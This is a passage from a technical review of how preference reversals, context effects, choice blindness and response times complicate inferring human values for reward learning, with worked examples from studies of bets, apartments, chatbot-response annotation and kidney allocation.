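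Changing the question can also reverse which option most people prefer. In another experiment that Slovic reviews, people chose between two highway safety programs, and 67% preferred the one that saved more lives at a higher cost per life. Other groups saw the same programs with one number missing and filled it in to make the two equally attractive. Their answers implied that only 4% would choose the program that saved more lives. A reward learner with β = 1 would infer from the choices that this program's reward is 0.71 higher than the other's, but from the filled-in numbers that it is 3.18 lower. People seem to give the most important attribute extra weight when they choose, perhaps because "it saves more lives" is easy to defend.

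### One at a time or side by side

Even when people use the same scale, they can rank options differently depending on whether they see them together. One of Christopher Hsee's 1996 experiments used two secondhand music dictionaries, one with 10,000 entries and in perfect condition, the other with 20,000 entries and a torn cover. People who saw only one dictionary offered an average of $24 for the first or $20 for the second. People who saw both offered an average of $19 for the first and $27 for the second. Hsee proposed that few people know whether 10,000 entries is a lot for a music dictionary until they see another one, but anyone can recognize a torn cover.

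Scoring a single chatbot answer is like the first condition, and comparing answers is like the second. Raters who see one answer may not realize that it leaves out half the relevant facts, though they will notice a spelling mistake. The omission may be obvious when they see the answers side by side. The comparison seems more informative in this case, but seeing options together can also exaggerate a difference that people wouldn't notice if they had only one of them.

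### One set of values and two procedures

Reversals don't prove that a person's values have changed. Busemeyer and Johnson (2003), in *Computational models of decision making*, describe a model in which the same values produce both the choices and the prices, and they developed the idea further in 2005. For choices, they use decision field theory, with attention moving between possible outcomes instead of attributes. For prices, they add a search:

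1. The person thinks of a candidate price and compares it with the bet.
2. If they prefer the money, they lower the price a little. If they prefer the bet, they raise it.
3. When a comparison feels like a tie, they stop and report the price.

People searching for a buying price start near the lowest possible amount, since they don't want to overpay, and people searching for a selling price start near the highest. Their comparisons between the bet and each price are noisy, so they may judge the two equal too early and settle on a price too close to where they started. This distorts prices most for bets with a wide range of outcomes.

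For a simplified version, suppose the search always covers three quarters of the distance from its starting point to the bet's average value:

| Bet (equal chances) | Average value | Buying price | Selling price |
|---|---|---|---|
| $36 or $48 | $42 | $40.50 | $43.50 |
| Nothing or $96 | $48 | $36 | $60 |

The narrow bet gets the higher buying price and the wide bet gets the higher selling price, although the values are fixed. Busemeyer and Johnson cite an experiment in which people priced these two bets this way. In their full model, the comparisons determine the distance covered, so it isn't a fixed fraction.

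The simplified version also reproduces the casino result. Both bets are worth 9 chips on average, so people would choose each about half the time. But the selling price would be 9.75 chips for the likely win and 26.5 for the long shot.

An observer who knows the procedure can work backward from 26.5 chips to the value of 9. This is the model's main attraction for reward learning, because prices and choices could then contribute to the same estimate. But an observer who wrongly assumes that the search started in the middle of the range, at 37 chips, would infer a value of 23 from the same price.

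*Preference reversals between intertemporal choice and pricing* (Kvam, Sokratous and colleagues, 2021) shows that an observer who ignores how people were asked can badly misjudge their preferences. Kvam and colleagues asked people to choose between smaller, sooner payments and larger, later ones, and to say how much they would pay for each. The 38 people who passed the checks favored the later payment in 32% of choices but priced it higher 54% of the time. Kvam and colleagues fitted the standard hyperbolic model, which divides a payment by 1 + *kt* after a delay of *t*. The logarithm of *k* was −0.04 for choices and −7.14 for prices. If these are natural logarithms and *t* is in days, $20 in 70 days is worth about 29 cents today according to people's choices and about $19 according to their prices. The estimate from prices was very uncertain, but even its upper limit was far below the estimate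 from choices.

Random variation also contributes to reversals. In *Is Preference Reversal Just Stochastic Variation?*, Braga found that randomly varying preferences could produce the lopsided pattern, but only with distributions that are hard to justify. In *Response mode and stochastic choice together explain preference reversals*, Collins and James (2015) observed fewer reversals when people matched a bet with a probability instead of a cash amount. An adequate model probably needs both noise and an account of how people answer the particular question.

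### What timing adds

Records of what people look at provide some direct evidence about the procedure, because they show which numbers have people's attention, which total response times alone can't show. Slovic describes a study by Schkade and Johnson, who hid the probabilities and payoffs on a computer screen and measured how long people spent looking at each. People who reversed their preferences spent a larger share of their time on the payoffs when pricing than when choosing, while people who didn't reverse showed little difference. The study also found strong evidence that people start from an anchor and adjust, as the search model assumes.

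Deadlines can reverse choices even when the question stays the same. Busemeyer and Johnson cite an experiment in which people in a hurry chose apartments with lower rents, but people with more time preferred more expensive apartments with other attractions. The simple drift-diffusion model can't produce this reversal. Lowering the boundary brings the choices closer to 50/50 but never past it, because the drift always points the same way.

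A version by the psychologist Adele Diederich lets people consider the most important attribute first and the others later. Suppose evidence moves toward the cheap apartment at 2 units per second for the first half second, while the person thinks about rent, and then toward the more expensive one at 1 unit per second. Ignoring noise, someone with a boundary of 0.5 chooses the cheap apartment after a quarter of a second. With a boundary of 2, the evidence for the cheap apartment peaks at 1, and the person chooses the more expensive one after 3.5 seconds. A method that treats a fast answer as a sign of a strong preference would misinterpret the quick choice, which reflects only the rent.

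### Values that people build when asked

Slovic draws a more radical conclusion from reversals. He thinks people often have no preference until a question makes them form one, and he illustrates this with a joke about a baseball umpire who says of pitches, "They ain't nothing till I call them." When the options are important, complex or unfamiliar, people have no master list of values to consult, so they build a preference from whatever the question brings to mind. They may start from an anchor, rely on the most important attribute, or look for a reason that makes one option seem clearly better.

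This disagreement affects what a reward learner can infer. If Busemeyer and Johnson are right, a learner with a good model of the procedure can remove its influence and recover the person's values. If Slovic is right, there may be no values left to recover once that influence is removed.

The best test would estimate someone's values from their choices, then use those values, unchanged, to predict their prices, response times and choices from larger menus. Busemeyer and Johnson point to several tests of this kind. Accurate predictions would support a common set of values, as long as the researchers had also fixed the starting points and other details of the procedure. Otherwise, they could explain any mismatch by adjusting those details, and would again face the problem of separating values from planning. If the values had to be re-estimated for every new question, that would support the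 view that people construct their preferences when asked.

Weaker evidence fits both views. In their experiment, Kvam and colleagues found that the more people chose the later payment in a pair, the more people tended to price it higher (rank correlation 0.54), and they suggest that a common value may lie behind both answers. But people who build a new preference each time would still use the same dollar amounts and delays, so their answers would also be correlated. The disappearance of reversals in strict markets is just as ambiguous, because the market may have revealed what people wanted all along, or people may have learned to give consistent answers.

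In choice-blindness experiments, people choose one of two photographs, and the experimenter secretly hands them the other and asks why they chose it. Most don't notice the swap. *Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026) cites a study in which the swapped choices carried over into people's later choices between faces. This is hard to reconcile with fixed values, at least for options people care little about, but it doesn't show that they have no settled view about, say, losing their jobs.

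### Feedback on AI outputs

Ratings and comparisons can disagree for chatbot answers as well as for bets. Bansal, Dang and Grover (2023), in *Peering Through Preferences*, collected both for the same responses and found that the preferences implied by the two disagreed about 60% of the time. A developer who trains on the ratings will therefore learn different preferences from one who trains on the comparisons, and neither dataset alone would reveal the disagreement.

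Wu adapted choice blindness to this kind of feedback. Fifty online workers each compared 20 pairs of chatbot responses and explained some of their choices on a separate page. On four of the 20 trials, that page showed the response they had rejected, under a heading that said they had selected it. Workers objected to only 18 of the 200 swaps, and 39 of the 50 objected to none. The explanations for the swaps were revealing:

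| What the explanation contained | Share of the 200 swaps |
|---|---|
| An explicit objection to the swap | 9% |
| Details of the response they had really chosen | 34.5% |
| Details of the swapped response | 21% |
| Only vague praise | 35.5% |

Wu concludes that annotators' preferences may not be stable. The 91% is weaker evidence for this than it seems. The swap came after the choice, so it couldn't have affected the choice, and ordinary annotation has no such swaps. A worker who chose the better response and then missed the swap still supplied a good label. More than a third of the explanations fit the original choice, which suggests that these workers remembered their reasons. The clearest sign of construction is the 21% who praised details of a response they had rejected. Testing whether the labels are stable would require asking the same people to compare the same pairs again later,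 which Wu leaves to future work.

In a separate experiment, Wu randomly reversed some of the labels in a public dataset of 160,800 comparisons, then trained reward models on it. Reversing 16% of the labels halved the average score gap between chosen and rejected responses for a small model, and reversing 33% halved it for a larger one. But reversing 30% lowered the small model's accuracy in picking the preferred response by only 4.5 percentage points.

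Under the Bradley-Terry formula, if people choose the better response 80% of the time, the inferred reward difference is 1.39. If 30% of the labels are then reversed, the better response still wins 62% of the time, so the ranking stays the same. But the inferred difference falls by about two-thirds, to 0.49. A developer who checks only accuracy could easily miss the drop.

Errors that depended on the pair did more harm. Reversing the 30% of labels with the smallest score gaps nearly destroyed the signal, while reversing the 30% with the largest gaps left it mostly intact. Wu suggests that choice blindness would affect close pairs most, but the evidence for this comes from AI judges, not the human workers. The experiment therefore shows how much damage unstable labels could do, but not how many labels are unstable.

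In *Position*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) look for instability in existing ratings and argue that some responses are non-attitudes, answers people give only because someone asked. In PRISM, a dataset of ratings of chatbot responses, one person rated the same reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100 on different occasions. The researchers found 44 cases in which a person's ratings of an identical exchange differed by at least 15 points. They classified 25 of these cases as non-attitudes and 14 as constructed preferences. These shares don't describe the dataset as a whole.

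Ghafouri and colleagues also examined ratings of how harmful various prompts are. When two prompts had the same meaning but different wording, 16.7% of people's pairs of ratings differed by more than 30 points out of 100. More consistent raters judged the prompts to be more harmful, by 13 points on average, and leaving out the inconsistent raters changed the majority verdict on 18.6% of prompts. This is good evidence that the effects of inconsistency don't average out. It's less clear that consistent raters are more trustworthy, because someone who gives every prompt 100 is perfectly consistent. Raters like that could account for part of the 13-point difference. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether filtering out inconsistent raters would produce better reward models.

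They accept that many comparisons with a clear difference in quality probably reflect stable preferences. They also accept that a richer model could fit the inconsistencies, but object that it would treat an absent preference as a very noisy one. More data can help with a noisy preference but not with an absent one, so collecting more ratings of "Hi there!" won't reveal anyone's values.

### The quick answer or the considered one

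Suppose a process model fits the apartment hunters' choices perfectly and predicts that one of them will switch from the cheap apartment to the more expensive one after two minutes' thought. The model predicts both choices, but an assistant that has to book an apartment still needs to know which one to act on.

The considered answer is usually the better guide to the deliberative reward, because the person has had time to think about more than one attribute, such as rent. But longer thought doesn't always bring people closer to that reward. The attraction and compromise effects are weaker when people have to hurry. People who expect to defend a decision may also choose the option that is easiest to argue for instead of the one they would enjoy. The quick answer might be the better guide for simple matters of taste, such as choosing a song or a sandwich.

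Choosing whichever procedure gives more sensible results doesn't avoid the problem. Kvam and colleagues suggest that asking impulsive people for prices could help them by making them more patient, but note that it also makes people favor riskier gambles. Anyone who uses prices to measure preferences about delay and choices to measure preferences about risk has already assumed that patience and caution are good and selected the evidence to match.

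Doctors have a similar problem with informed consent. Slovic describes the philosopher Douglas MacLean's argument that if a patient's preference depends on how the doctor presents the treatments, the doctor can't just lay out the options and defer to the patient. The doctor is helping to form the preference and should do so consciously, without dominating the patient. Slovic favors the same approach to public surveys about the environment, where designers would help people form a defensible judgment rather than try to uncover an existing one. For reward learning, this would mean deciding what raters should know, how long they should think and which question they should answer, and justifying those decisions by something other than how well a model fits the answers.

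## Refitting recorded choices with context-sensitive models

Reward learners often have to work with recorded choices, so they can't redesign the question or remove a decoy. But with a model of how the other options influenced each choice, they may be able to remove that influence from their estimates of people's values. In *Preference Learning of Latent Decision Utilities with a Human-like Model* (2024), De Peuter, Zhu and colleagues tested this idea on four datasets of human choices. They started from a psychological theory in which people value an option the same whatever else is on offer.

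### How stable values can produce context effects

The theory comes from *Why Contextual Preference Reversals Maximize Expected Value* (Howes, Warren and colleagues, 2016). It assumes that people choose as well as they can with imperfect information. A buyer comparing cars A, B and D can make only a rough estimate of what each is worth, because that requires weighing price against fuel economy. The buyer can much more easily see which car is cheaper and which uses less fuel. The buyer combines the rough estimates with these comparisons and picks the car with the highest expected value.

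The comparisons are useful even when they involve a car nobody would buy. Suppose the buyer knows only that A is better than D. The three cars have six possible orders of value, all equally likely at first. A is better than D in three of them, and better than B in two of those three. The probability that A is better than B is therefore 2/3, although the buyer hasn't compared A with B.

This information matters less when the rough estimates are accurate. Suppose that car values have a standard deviation of 1 and that the buyer's estimates for all three cars are equal. If the errors in the estimates also have a standard deviation of 1, learning that A beats D puts A's expected value 0.40 above B's. The lead falls to 0.25 if the errors have a standard deviation of 0.5, and to 0.06 if it is 0.1. In their simulations of the full theory, Howes and colleagues likewise found no attraction effect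 when the estimates were exact and larger effects as the noise increased. The theory also fits the results of *The Effect of Expected Value on Attraction Effect Preference Reversals* (Farmer, Warren and colleagues, 2016), in which the attraction effect persisted when choices had consequences but disappeared when one option was worth much more than the other.

Howes and colleagues compared their theory with an earlier experiment by Douglas Wedell. In one problem, people chose between an 83% chance of $12 and a 67% chance of $15. The decoy was either a 78% chance of $10, which is worse than the first gamble, or a 62% chance of $13, which is worse than the second. In about 20% of cases, people chose the first gamble when shown the first decoy and the second gamble when shown the second decoy. After adjusting three parameters, Howes and colleagues matched the experiment's choice rates with a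 typical error of 1.2 percentage points.

The theory also produces compromise and similarity effects, but the evidence is mixed for its prediction about phantom decoys, which are attractive options that people see but can't choose. It predicts that a phantom will reduce choices of the option it beats. One study of gambles found this, but in an experiment with 262 people choosing consumer products, 79 reliably did the opposite and only 27 behaved as predicted.

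Using the decoy as evidence makes sense only if nobody chose it to influence the buyer. If a dealer deliberately picks a D that is worse than A, the buyer learns nothing about A from the fact that it beats D, and the probability that A is better than B returns to 1/2. A buyer who still treats D as evidence is misapplying a usually sound inference. Either way, the buyer's values are the same with and without D, so a reward learner that accepts the theory should infer one set of values from both menus.

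*Learning What to Want* argues instead that value itself depends on context. If a decoy taught people something about a stable value, they should still know it when they next see the original pair. But researchers can produce context effects repeatedly, which suggests that people return to their earlier preference. Howes and colleagues' theory could explain this if people forget the comparison and estimate the values again for each choice. A learner that uses the theory therefore assumes, rather than shows, that people have stable values.

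### Two neural networks in place of a long calculation

To infer values, De Peuter and colleagues need the probability that a person with given values would make each recorded choice. The record shows the options and the choice, but not what the person perceived. The probability is therefore an average over everything the person might have perceived:

$$P(y \mid x, w, \theta) = \iint P(y \mid \tilde u, \tilde o, w, \theta)\; P(\tilde o \mid x, \theta)\; P(\tilde u \mid x, w, \theta)\; d\tilde o\, d\tilde u$$

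Here *x* is the set of options and *y* is the choice. The weights *w* describe how much the person values each attribute, and θ contains the noise levels. The person perceives rough estimates of value, *ũ*, and an ordering of the options on each attribute, *õ*.

Calculating this average exactly is impractical. The first factor requires a long calculation because the person's best choice depends on all the sets of options that could have produced the same perceptions. The observer must then average over the possible perceptions and repeat the calculation for every candidate set of weights. For gambles with two attributes and fixed values, Howes and colleagues needed a table of 1.26 billion possible perceptions and up to 50 billion simulated samples.

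De Peuter and colleagues replace the calculation with two neural networks:

1. The first network learns to predict the true values of options from noisy perceptions of them, using simulated menus, weights and noise levels. Minimizing the squared error teaches it the expected values that the theory says people use.
2. The second network learns to predict the simulated person's choice directly from the menu, the weights and the noise levels. A learner can then adjust the weights and noise levels until the predictions match real people's choices.

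Both networks can be trained without human choices. On sets of three gambles, the first network ranked the options in the same order as the slower method 92% of the time.

### Predicting choices in four datasets

De Peuter and colleagues compared this cognitive model with a Bradley-Terry model and two variants that allow for context. A model by Amanda Bower and Laura Balzano assumes that people consider only the most salient attributes, meaning those that vary most among the options on offer. The linear context logit, from Tomlinson and Benson (2020), in *Learning Interpretable Feature Context Effects in Discrete Choice*, lets the average attributes of the menu change the weights:

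$$P(i) \propto \exp\big((w + A\bar x)\cdot x_i\big)$$

The attributes of option *i* are *x<sub>i</sub>*, and *x̄* is their average over the menu. The matrix *A* determines how much each attribute's average changes each weight. In Tomlinson and Benson's example, a diner cares more about wine and less about quick service when the restaurants on offer are expensive. With fixed weights, this diner would prefer a steakhouse to a more luxurious restaurant by 2 units, but with the adjusted weights, the diner prefers the luxurious restaurant by 2 units.

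De Peuter and colleagues also tested a combined model, which adds the linear context logit's changing weights to the cognitive model. All the models valued each option as a weighted sum of its attributes. The four datasets were quite different:

- In the hotel data, each person chose among three hotels described by price and review rating.
- In the district data, people judged which of two voting districts had the more compact shape. The models used six geometric measures of each district.
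- In the car data, people chose among six hypothetical alternative-fuel cars with 21 attributes.
- In the property data, people ranked three rental properties by value for money, and the first place counted as the choice. Each person answered hundreds of questions, so De Peuter and colleagues fitted the models to each person separately.

They measured how much probability each model gave to choices that they had left out of the fitting. The table converts their scores to average probabilities (geometric means):

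| Data | Guessing | Bradley-Terry | Salient attributes | Linear context logit | Cognitive model | Combined model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hotels | 33.3% | 38.9% | 38.9% | 40.3% | 41.4% | 41.4% |
| Districts | 50.0% | 52.8% | 52.9% | 54.1% | 53.4% | 54.3% |
| Cars | 16.7% | 20.3% | 20.3% | 21.0% | 20.7% | 20.4% |
| Properties | 33.3% | 53.3% | 53.3% | 54.2% | 54.2% | 54.6% |

The combined model was significantly better than the three rivals on hotels, districts and properties, but it never improved on Bradley-Terry by more than 2.5 percentage points. The original experimenters had designed the hotel and property menus to produce context effects, so the gains might be smaller for records of ordinary choices.

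The linear context logit predicted car choices best, though its lead over the plain cognitive model wasn't significant. De Peuter and colleagues suspect that their networks had too few car menus to learn from. For hotels and districts, the researchers could generate new menus from 200 real hotels or 21,778 real districts. But the car menus depended on details of each participant, such as income, so the networks had to train on the menus in the dataset.

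Although the linear context logit did best on the car data, it may not have found the right values. It has 462 parameters for 21 attributes, and Tomlinson and Benson show that the car choices don't determine them all without an extra constraint, such as a penalty on large parameters. Different sets of parameters can therefore predict the recorded choices equally well.

The district result is also hard to interpret, because with only two options a linear context logit can be equivalent to fixed values with diminishing returns. Suppose the weight on a single attribute is 3 minus the average amount of it in the two options. An option with 2 units beats an option with 1 unit by 1.5. The fixed value function 3*x* − *x*²/2 gives the same difference for this pair and every other. Better predictions for pairs may therefore show only that a weighted sum was too simple.

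### Checking values against rankings

Testing a model on left-out choices shows how well it predicts more answers of the same kind. The district data allow a separate check on the inferred values, because small groups of participants had also ranked six sets of districts by compactness. De Peuter and colleagues fitted each model to the pairwise judgments, ranked the districts using the inferred weights, and compared these rankings with the participants' own.

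They measured agreement with Kendall's τ, which is the share of pairs in the same order minus the share in the opposite order. For three models, they also reported the result without regularization, which pushes a model's parameters toward values chosen in advance:

| Model | Kendall's τ | Pairs in the same order | τ without regularization |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bradley-Terry | 0.16 | 58% | |
| Salient attributes | 0.22 | 61% | |
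| Linear context logit | 0.29 | 64% | −0.36 |
| Cognitive model | 0.62 | 81% | −0.17 |
| Combined model | 0.53 | 76% | −0.04 |

The linear context logit predicted district choices better than the plain cognitive model, but its weights agreed much less with the rankings, so better prediction did not bring better recovery of values. The comparison may be a little unfair to the linear context logit, since ranking districts by its basic weights leaves out any diminishing returns captured by the matrix *A*.

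A τ of 0.62 is the best evidence in the paper that a cognitive model can recover values better than Bradley-Terry, but it depends heavily on the regularization. Without regularization, the cognitive model's weights agreed with the rankings less than random weights would on average. De Peuter and colleagues think this happened because participants had different ideas of compactness, and fitting a single set of weights to all of them made their disagreements look like context effects. They therefore pushed the errors in attribute comparisons toward zero and set the noise in the value estimates close to 25. They tuned these settings on one of the six rankings and included that ranking in the final average.

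The scores for predicting choices come from fits without this regularization, so the version of the cognitive model that predicted district choices better than Bradley-Terry was different from the one that agreed with the rankings.

The noise level of 25 is also a problem because the networks for the district data had trained mostly on noise levels below 4. If both numbers use the same scale, the second network was working far outside its training range, and its output may not have matched the theory there. Under the theory, so much noise would make the value estimates nearly useless, and a person's choice would depend almost entirely on which district was ahead on which measures. People may well judge compactness that way, but it is a special case of the theory.

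De Peuter and colleagues also report that the advantage over the other models is significant (p < 0.001), but the test they used can't give a p-value below about 0.016 with only six rankings. They presumably counted repeated fits of the same data as separate evidence. A more convincing test would fix the regularization in advance and use many new rankings. It would also help to test choices about things people want for themselves, since compactness is a judgment about shapes.

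### Learning from 25 questions

A theory should help most when data are scarce, because it supplies context effects that a flexible model would have to learn. De Peuter and colleagues tested this on 75 people from the property data. For each person, the system repeatedly picked the recorded question expected to be most informative, looked up the person's answer and updated its estimates. After each of the 25 questions, they measured how well the system predicted the person's remaining answers.

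Both versions of the cognitive model predicted better than the other three models from the first answer onward. The linear context logit had nearly matched them when given all the data, but here it fell well behind. This is good evidence that the theory reduces the amount of data needed when the menus resemble those it was built to explain. However, the test measured only predictions and used menus designed to produce context effects. The plain cognitive model also took about 20 hours of computing per person, or 48 minutes per question, which is longer than a real person would wait. Bradley-Terry took 8 seconds in total.

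The paper also describes three design tasks with simulated people. In two of them, a system learned a designer's priorities for a car's crash structure or a water drainage network, and usually made good recommendations after about 10 questions. The simulated designers chose according to the same network that the system used to infer their priorities, so the results show that the method can recover priorities when the model is exactly right, but not that the model is right about human designers.

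In the third task, simulated chemists had different priorities when choosing a route for making a molecule. Software that had learned their priorities suggested better routes than the same software with one fixed set of priorities. But a Bradley-Terry model might have learned those priorities too.

### Learning context effects without a theory

With enough data, a model can learn context effects directly from choices. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *DeepHalo*, give each option a basic utility and then add adjustments for the other options on the menu:

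$$u_j(S) = v_j + \sum_k v_{j,k} + \sum_{k,l} v_{j,kl} + \dots$$

The second term contains the effect of each other option *k* on option *j*, the third contains the joint effects of pairs, and so on. Earlier context-dependent utility models usually stopped at the second term. DeepHalo uses a neural network to calculate the adjustments from the options' attributes, and its designer can limit how many options interact at once. If such a model includes all the terms and uses no attributes, it can reproduce any pattern of choices, because each option's utility on a given menu can be the logarithm of its share of the choices from that menu.

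This flexibility makes the utilities difficult to interpret as values. In an example from Zhang and colleagues, half the customers want a cola and half want a lemon-lime drink. Coke and 7-Up each get 50% of the choices when they are the only options. When Pepsi is added, Coke falls to 1% and 7-Up stays at 50%, because nearly everyone who wants a cola prefers Pepsi. In the model, Coke's utility relative to 7-Up falls by 3.9 units, but two groups of customers with fixed preferences would produce the same choices.

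Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that even perfect knowledge of the choice probabilities wouldn't determine the individual adjustments. If a decoy raises the log odds of A over B by 0.4, A's utility may have risen by 0.4 or B's may have fallen by 0.4. The choices show only the relative change, so someone estimating how much people value A can't tell from them whether A's utility changed.

Flexible models predict well on large datasets. Zhang and colleagues used 81,086 records of how people in London traveled. The noisy-rational formula, with a weighted sum of attributes as the reward, gave the chosen means of transport an average probability of 42.1% on new trips, while DeepHalo gave it 52.6%. However, a flexible model whose utilities don't depend on the menu reached 50.5%, so most of the improvement came from describing the options and travelers better, not from context. On 275,609 hotel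 bookings, the model without menu effects accounted for about half of the improvement in log probability.

Menus in everyday records also aren't random. Tomlinson and Benson found that people booked more expensive hotels when the search results had higher star ratings, but they warn that such patterns are only correlations. Someone who wants a luxurious hotel may search in a way that brings up luxurious hotels. Their fixed preferences would then explain both the menu and the choice. Removing the apparent context effect would therefore remove part of what they value from the estimate of their preferences.

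A compromise is to use neural networks within a psychological theory. Joshua Peterson and colleagues (2021), for example, used them to implement and test cognitive models of choices between gambles. Cousins, Keswani and colleagues (2025) say in *Towards Cognitively-Faithful Decision-Making Models to Improve AI Alignment* that this work shows how well different theories fit, but doesn't provide a way to learn how a particular person decides.

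### Learning people's shortcuts

Cousins and colleagues try to learn such individual decision rules from comparisons. They assume that people first simplify each attribute and then combine the results. For example, someone deciding which of two patients should get a kidney might care whether a patient has any dependents but ignore how many. The model learns a separate curve for each attribute, and the curve for one attribute can depend on the value of another.

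They tested the model on two studies of kidney allocation, with 15 and 40 participants, fitting each person separately:

| Model | Correct predictions, first study | Correct predictions, second study |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 90% | 89% |
| Drift-diffusion model, with response times | 89% | 88% |
| Learned decision rules | 90% | 90% |

The learned rules hardly improved the predictions, but they described in more detail how people seemed to decide. One participant appeared to treat any number of dependents almost alike, and to consider the years of life a transplant would add only when a patient had no dependents. The model also recovered the thresholds that Cousins and colleagues built into simulated participants, such as an extra point for patients who had waited more than six years.

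In its probabilistic form, this model still follows the Bradley-Terry formula, with the learned scores as rewards, so all the shortcuts become part of the reward function. A person might ignore the number of dependents because they believe that a parent of one and a parent of four have equal claims, or because they find it too tiring to keep track of the number. The same curve fits both cases, but an allocation system should probably copy the belief and not the shortcut.

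The model also can't represent some common inconsistencies, because Cousins and colleagues assume that the order of the two patients doesn't matter and that a person's choices between A and B, and between B and C, determine the probability of choosing A over C. They describe these as properties of an ideal process and acknowledge that real decisions sometimes violate them. They leave open whether an AI system should follow the process people actually use or an idealized version of it.

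### Menus of different sizes and options without attributes

De Peuter and colleagues' method works only with a fixed number of options, so a shop that displays six products on one page and seven on the next would need separate networks for each. Training the two networks for pairs of districts took 44 hours on ordinary processors. DeepHalo handles menus of different sizes by filling the empty places with blanks, and the linear context logit needs only the average attributes of the options on offer.

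When these methods use attributes, somebody must first describe the options in numbers. This is easy for hotels with prices and ratings. For answers from a language model, a developer would have to choose attributes such as accuracy, length and politeness, and then measure them. If the list leaves out something people care about, a better model of how they compare the listed attributes won't recover it.

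De Peuter and colleagues point out that their model could be applied to language-model answers described in this way, but would leave out the work of reading and interpreting them. The theory allows for mistakes in comparing two known attributes, but the raters in Xing's example who overlook the dangerous dose make a different kind of mistake. A model of them would have to include what they noticed while reading.

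## Response times in recorded human decisions

A computer can record how long a person took to choose between two hotels or two chatbot answers without anyone describing the options in numbers. Response times are therefore available for kinds of feedback that De Peuter and colleagues' method can't easily handle. But most of the evidence that response times indicate preference strength comes from simulated people who follow the drift-diffusion model exactly, while real people's response times also vary because they skim, reread, get tired and are interrupted.

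### Predicting new choices in the laboratory

Laboratory results mostly favor modeling response times along with choices. *Improving out-of-sample predictions using response times* (Clithero, 2018) compared a logistic model of choices, which uses the Bradley-Terry formula, with a drift-diffusion model of both choices and response times. In both experiments, the drift-diffusion model was better at predicting choices outside the data used for fitting, and it also predicted how long people would take.

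In *Using a neuroeconomic model of the decision process improves out-of-sample predictions*, Clithero reports that the gain was small when the options' values were very similar or very different, and substantial in between. In the simulations, response times added the most information about very strong preferences. The two findings are compatible because a more precise estimate of a strong preference rarely changes the prediction that the person will choose the better option.

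Response times may be especially useful for predicting the choices of people whose data weren't used to fit the model. In the consumer-choice experiments in *Using Process Data to Improve Choice Predictions*, a diffusion model predicted choices better than a standard logit model, and its advantage was larger for new consumers than for new choices by the same consumers. Sun and colleagues found the same pattern in choices between food gambles.

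Other researchers have used response times without relying on such a simple diffusion model of value. Shvartsman and colleagues (2024) added them to Gaussian processes, flexible models that assume similar options have similar values. According to *ResponseRank*, their work suggests that response times often correlate with the value differences a model learns from choices alone. In *Improving Risky-Choice Predictions Using Response Times*, Alós-Ferrer and Garagnani predicted choices between gambles better than standard utility models did on two datasets. Their method doesn't assume a formula for utility or that noise is symmetric, so part of the gain may come from dropping the formula rather than from using response times. As a proof of concept, economists have also recovered some individual preferences from response times alone, using the fact that people tend to be slowest when they are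 nearly indifferent.

### Less money today or ten dollars later

Two analyses of one experiment give a better idea of how much response times help. In the experiment, Amasino and colleagues asked 100 people to make about 141 choices each between a smaller amount of money today and $10 later. The immediate amounts ranged from $0.50 to $9.50, and the delays from one day to a year.

Echenique, Fallah and Jordan (2025), in *A General Framework for Estimating Preferences Using Response Time Data*, fitted three models to each person's first 100 choices and used them to predict the remaining 40 or so:

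| Model | Data used for fitting | Wrong predictions |
|---|---|---|
| Drift-diffusion | Choices and times | 6.3% |
| Drift-diffusion, equivalent to Bradley-Terry | Choices only | 7.5% |
| Race between the options | Choices and times | 12.2% |

Adding response times to the diffusion model prevented about one mistake in every 80 predictions, a modest gain that depended on the process model. The race model, in which evidence for each option builds up separately and the first option to reach a threshold is chosen, made more mistakes than the model that ignored times. Recording times therefore doesn't help if researchers interpret them with the wrong model.

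The diffusion model also seemed to predict response times well. On average, 95% of the recorded times fell within one standard deviation of the predicted mean. But if the simple model were exactly right, that range would contain only about 80%, so the real times varied less than predicted. Reading and pressing a key could explain this, since they make every response longer without adding much variation. A few very slow answers could also have inflated the predicted spread.

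Using response times raised the estimated discount factor for almost 90% of people, so they appeared more patient. Echenique and colleagues consider these estimates more credible because the model with response times predicts choices better. Better prediction gives the estimates some support, but the experiment did not measure patience separately. In the voting-district data, the model that predicted choices better agreed less well with people's rankings.

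In the second analysis, Echenique and colleagues (2026) tested the weighted vote for anonymous people with different values. They pooled 13,793 of the same choices from 98 of the participants. They estimated each person's weights on money and delay from choices alone, then averaged each weight across people. The target was the ratio of the two averages, which they tried to recover from up to 5,000 answers without names.

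The measure of success was cosine similarity, which is 1 when two sets of weights point in the same direction. The weighted vote reached about 0.998, which is about 4 degrees from the target, while Bradley-Terry leveled off at 0.993 to 0.994, which is 6 or 7 degrees away. Both were close, but the weighted vote was closer, as the theory predicts.

The target contained no response times, so it didn't favor the weighted vote by construction. For the same reason, the test can't show that response times reveal anything about values that a long record of each person's choices would miss. The response times partly made up for not knowing who gave which answer. The average also counts people with very consistent choices more heavily, because Bradley-Terry assigns them larger weights.

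### Where the diffusion model misses response times

*When does the drift diffusion model fail in risky choice?* (Hellmann and Pachur, 2026) uses 14 public datasets, because a single experiment may happen to suit the model. The datasets contain 199,157 choices between risky options by 1,388 people. The paper fits a diffusion model whose drift comes from cumulative prospect theory, a standard account of how people distort probabilities and weigh gains and losses.

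Some datasets showed the expected link between strong preferences and fast decisions much more clearly than others. In decisions about money with explicit probabilities, the model generally fitted poorly when people accepted or rejected a gamble or chose between two simple gambles. It fitted satisfactorily when they chose between gambles with more than one nonzero outcome.

Hellmann and Pachur also fitted prospect theory to the choices without the response times. The two sets of preference estimates were similar, with concordance correlations between 0.73 and 0.87, where 1 would mean identical estimates. The estimates were similar even where the model described the times badly.

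This result suggests that a poor model of response times need not ruin the inferred preferences, though including the times may not greatly change them either. The choices probably kept the estimates stable, so a method that relies more heavily on times might be more affected by a poor model of them. Hellmann and Pachur conclude that a full account of response times must include how people acquire information. That seems even more important for long chatbot answers, where people spend much of their time reading.

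### Using only the order of the times

One way to avoid a detailed model of response times is to use only their order. The method in *ResponseRank* assumes that, among similar judgments, a faster answer means a stronger preference:

1. It groups comparisons that should have comparable times, such as those by one annotator, and can divide them further by text length.
2. Within each group, it sorts the answers from fastest to slowest.
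3. It trains the reward model to give the chosen option a higher reward than the rejected one in every comparison, with larger differences for faster answers.

Suppose an annotator makes one fast choice and one slow one. If the model's reward differences between the chosen and rejected options are *s*<sub>fast</sub> and *s*<sub>slow</sub>, training maximizes

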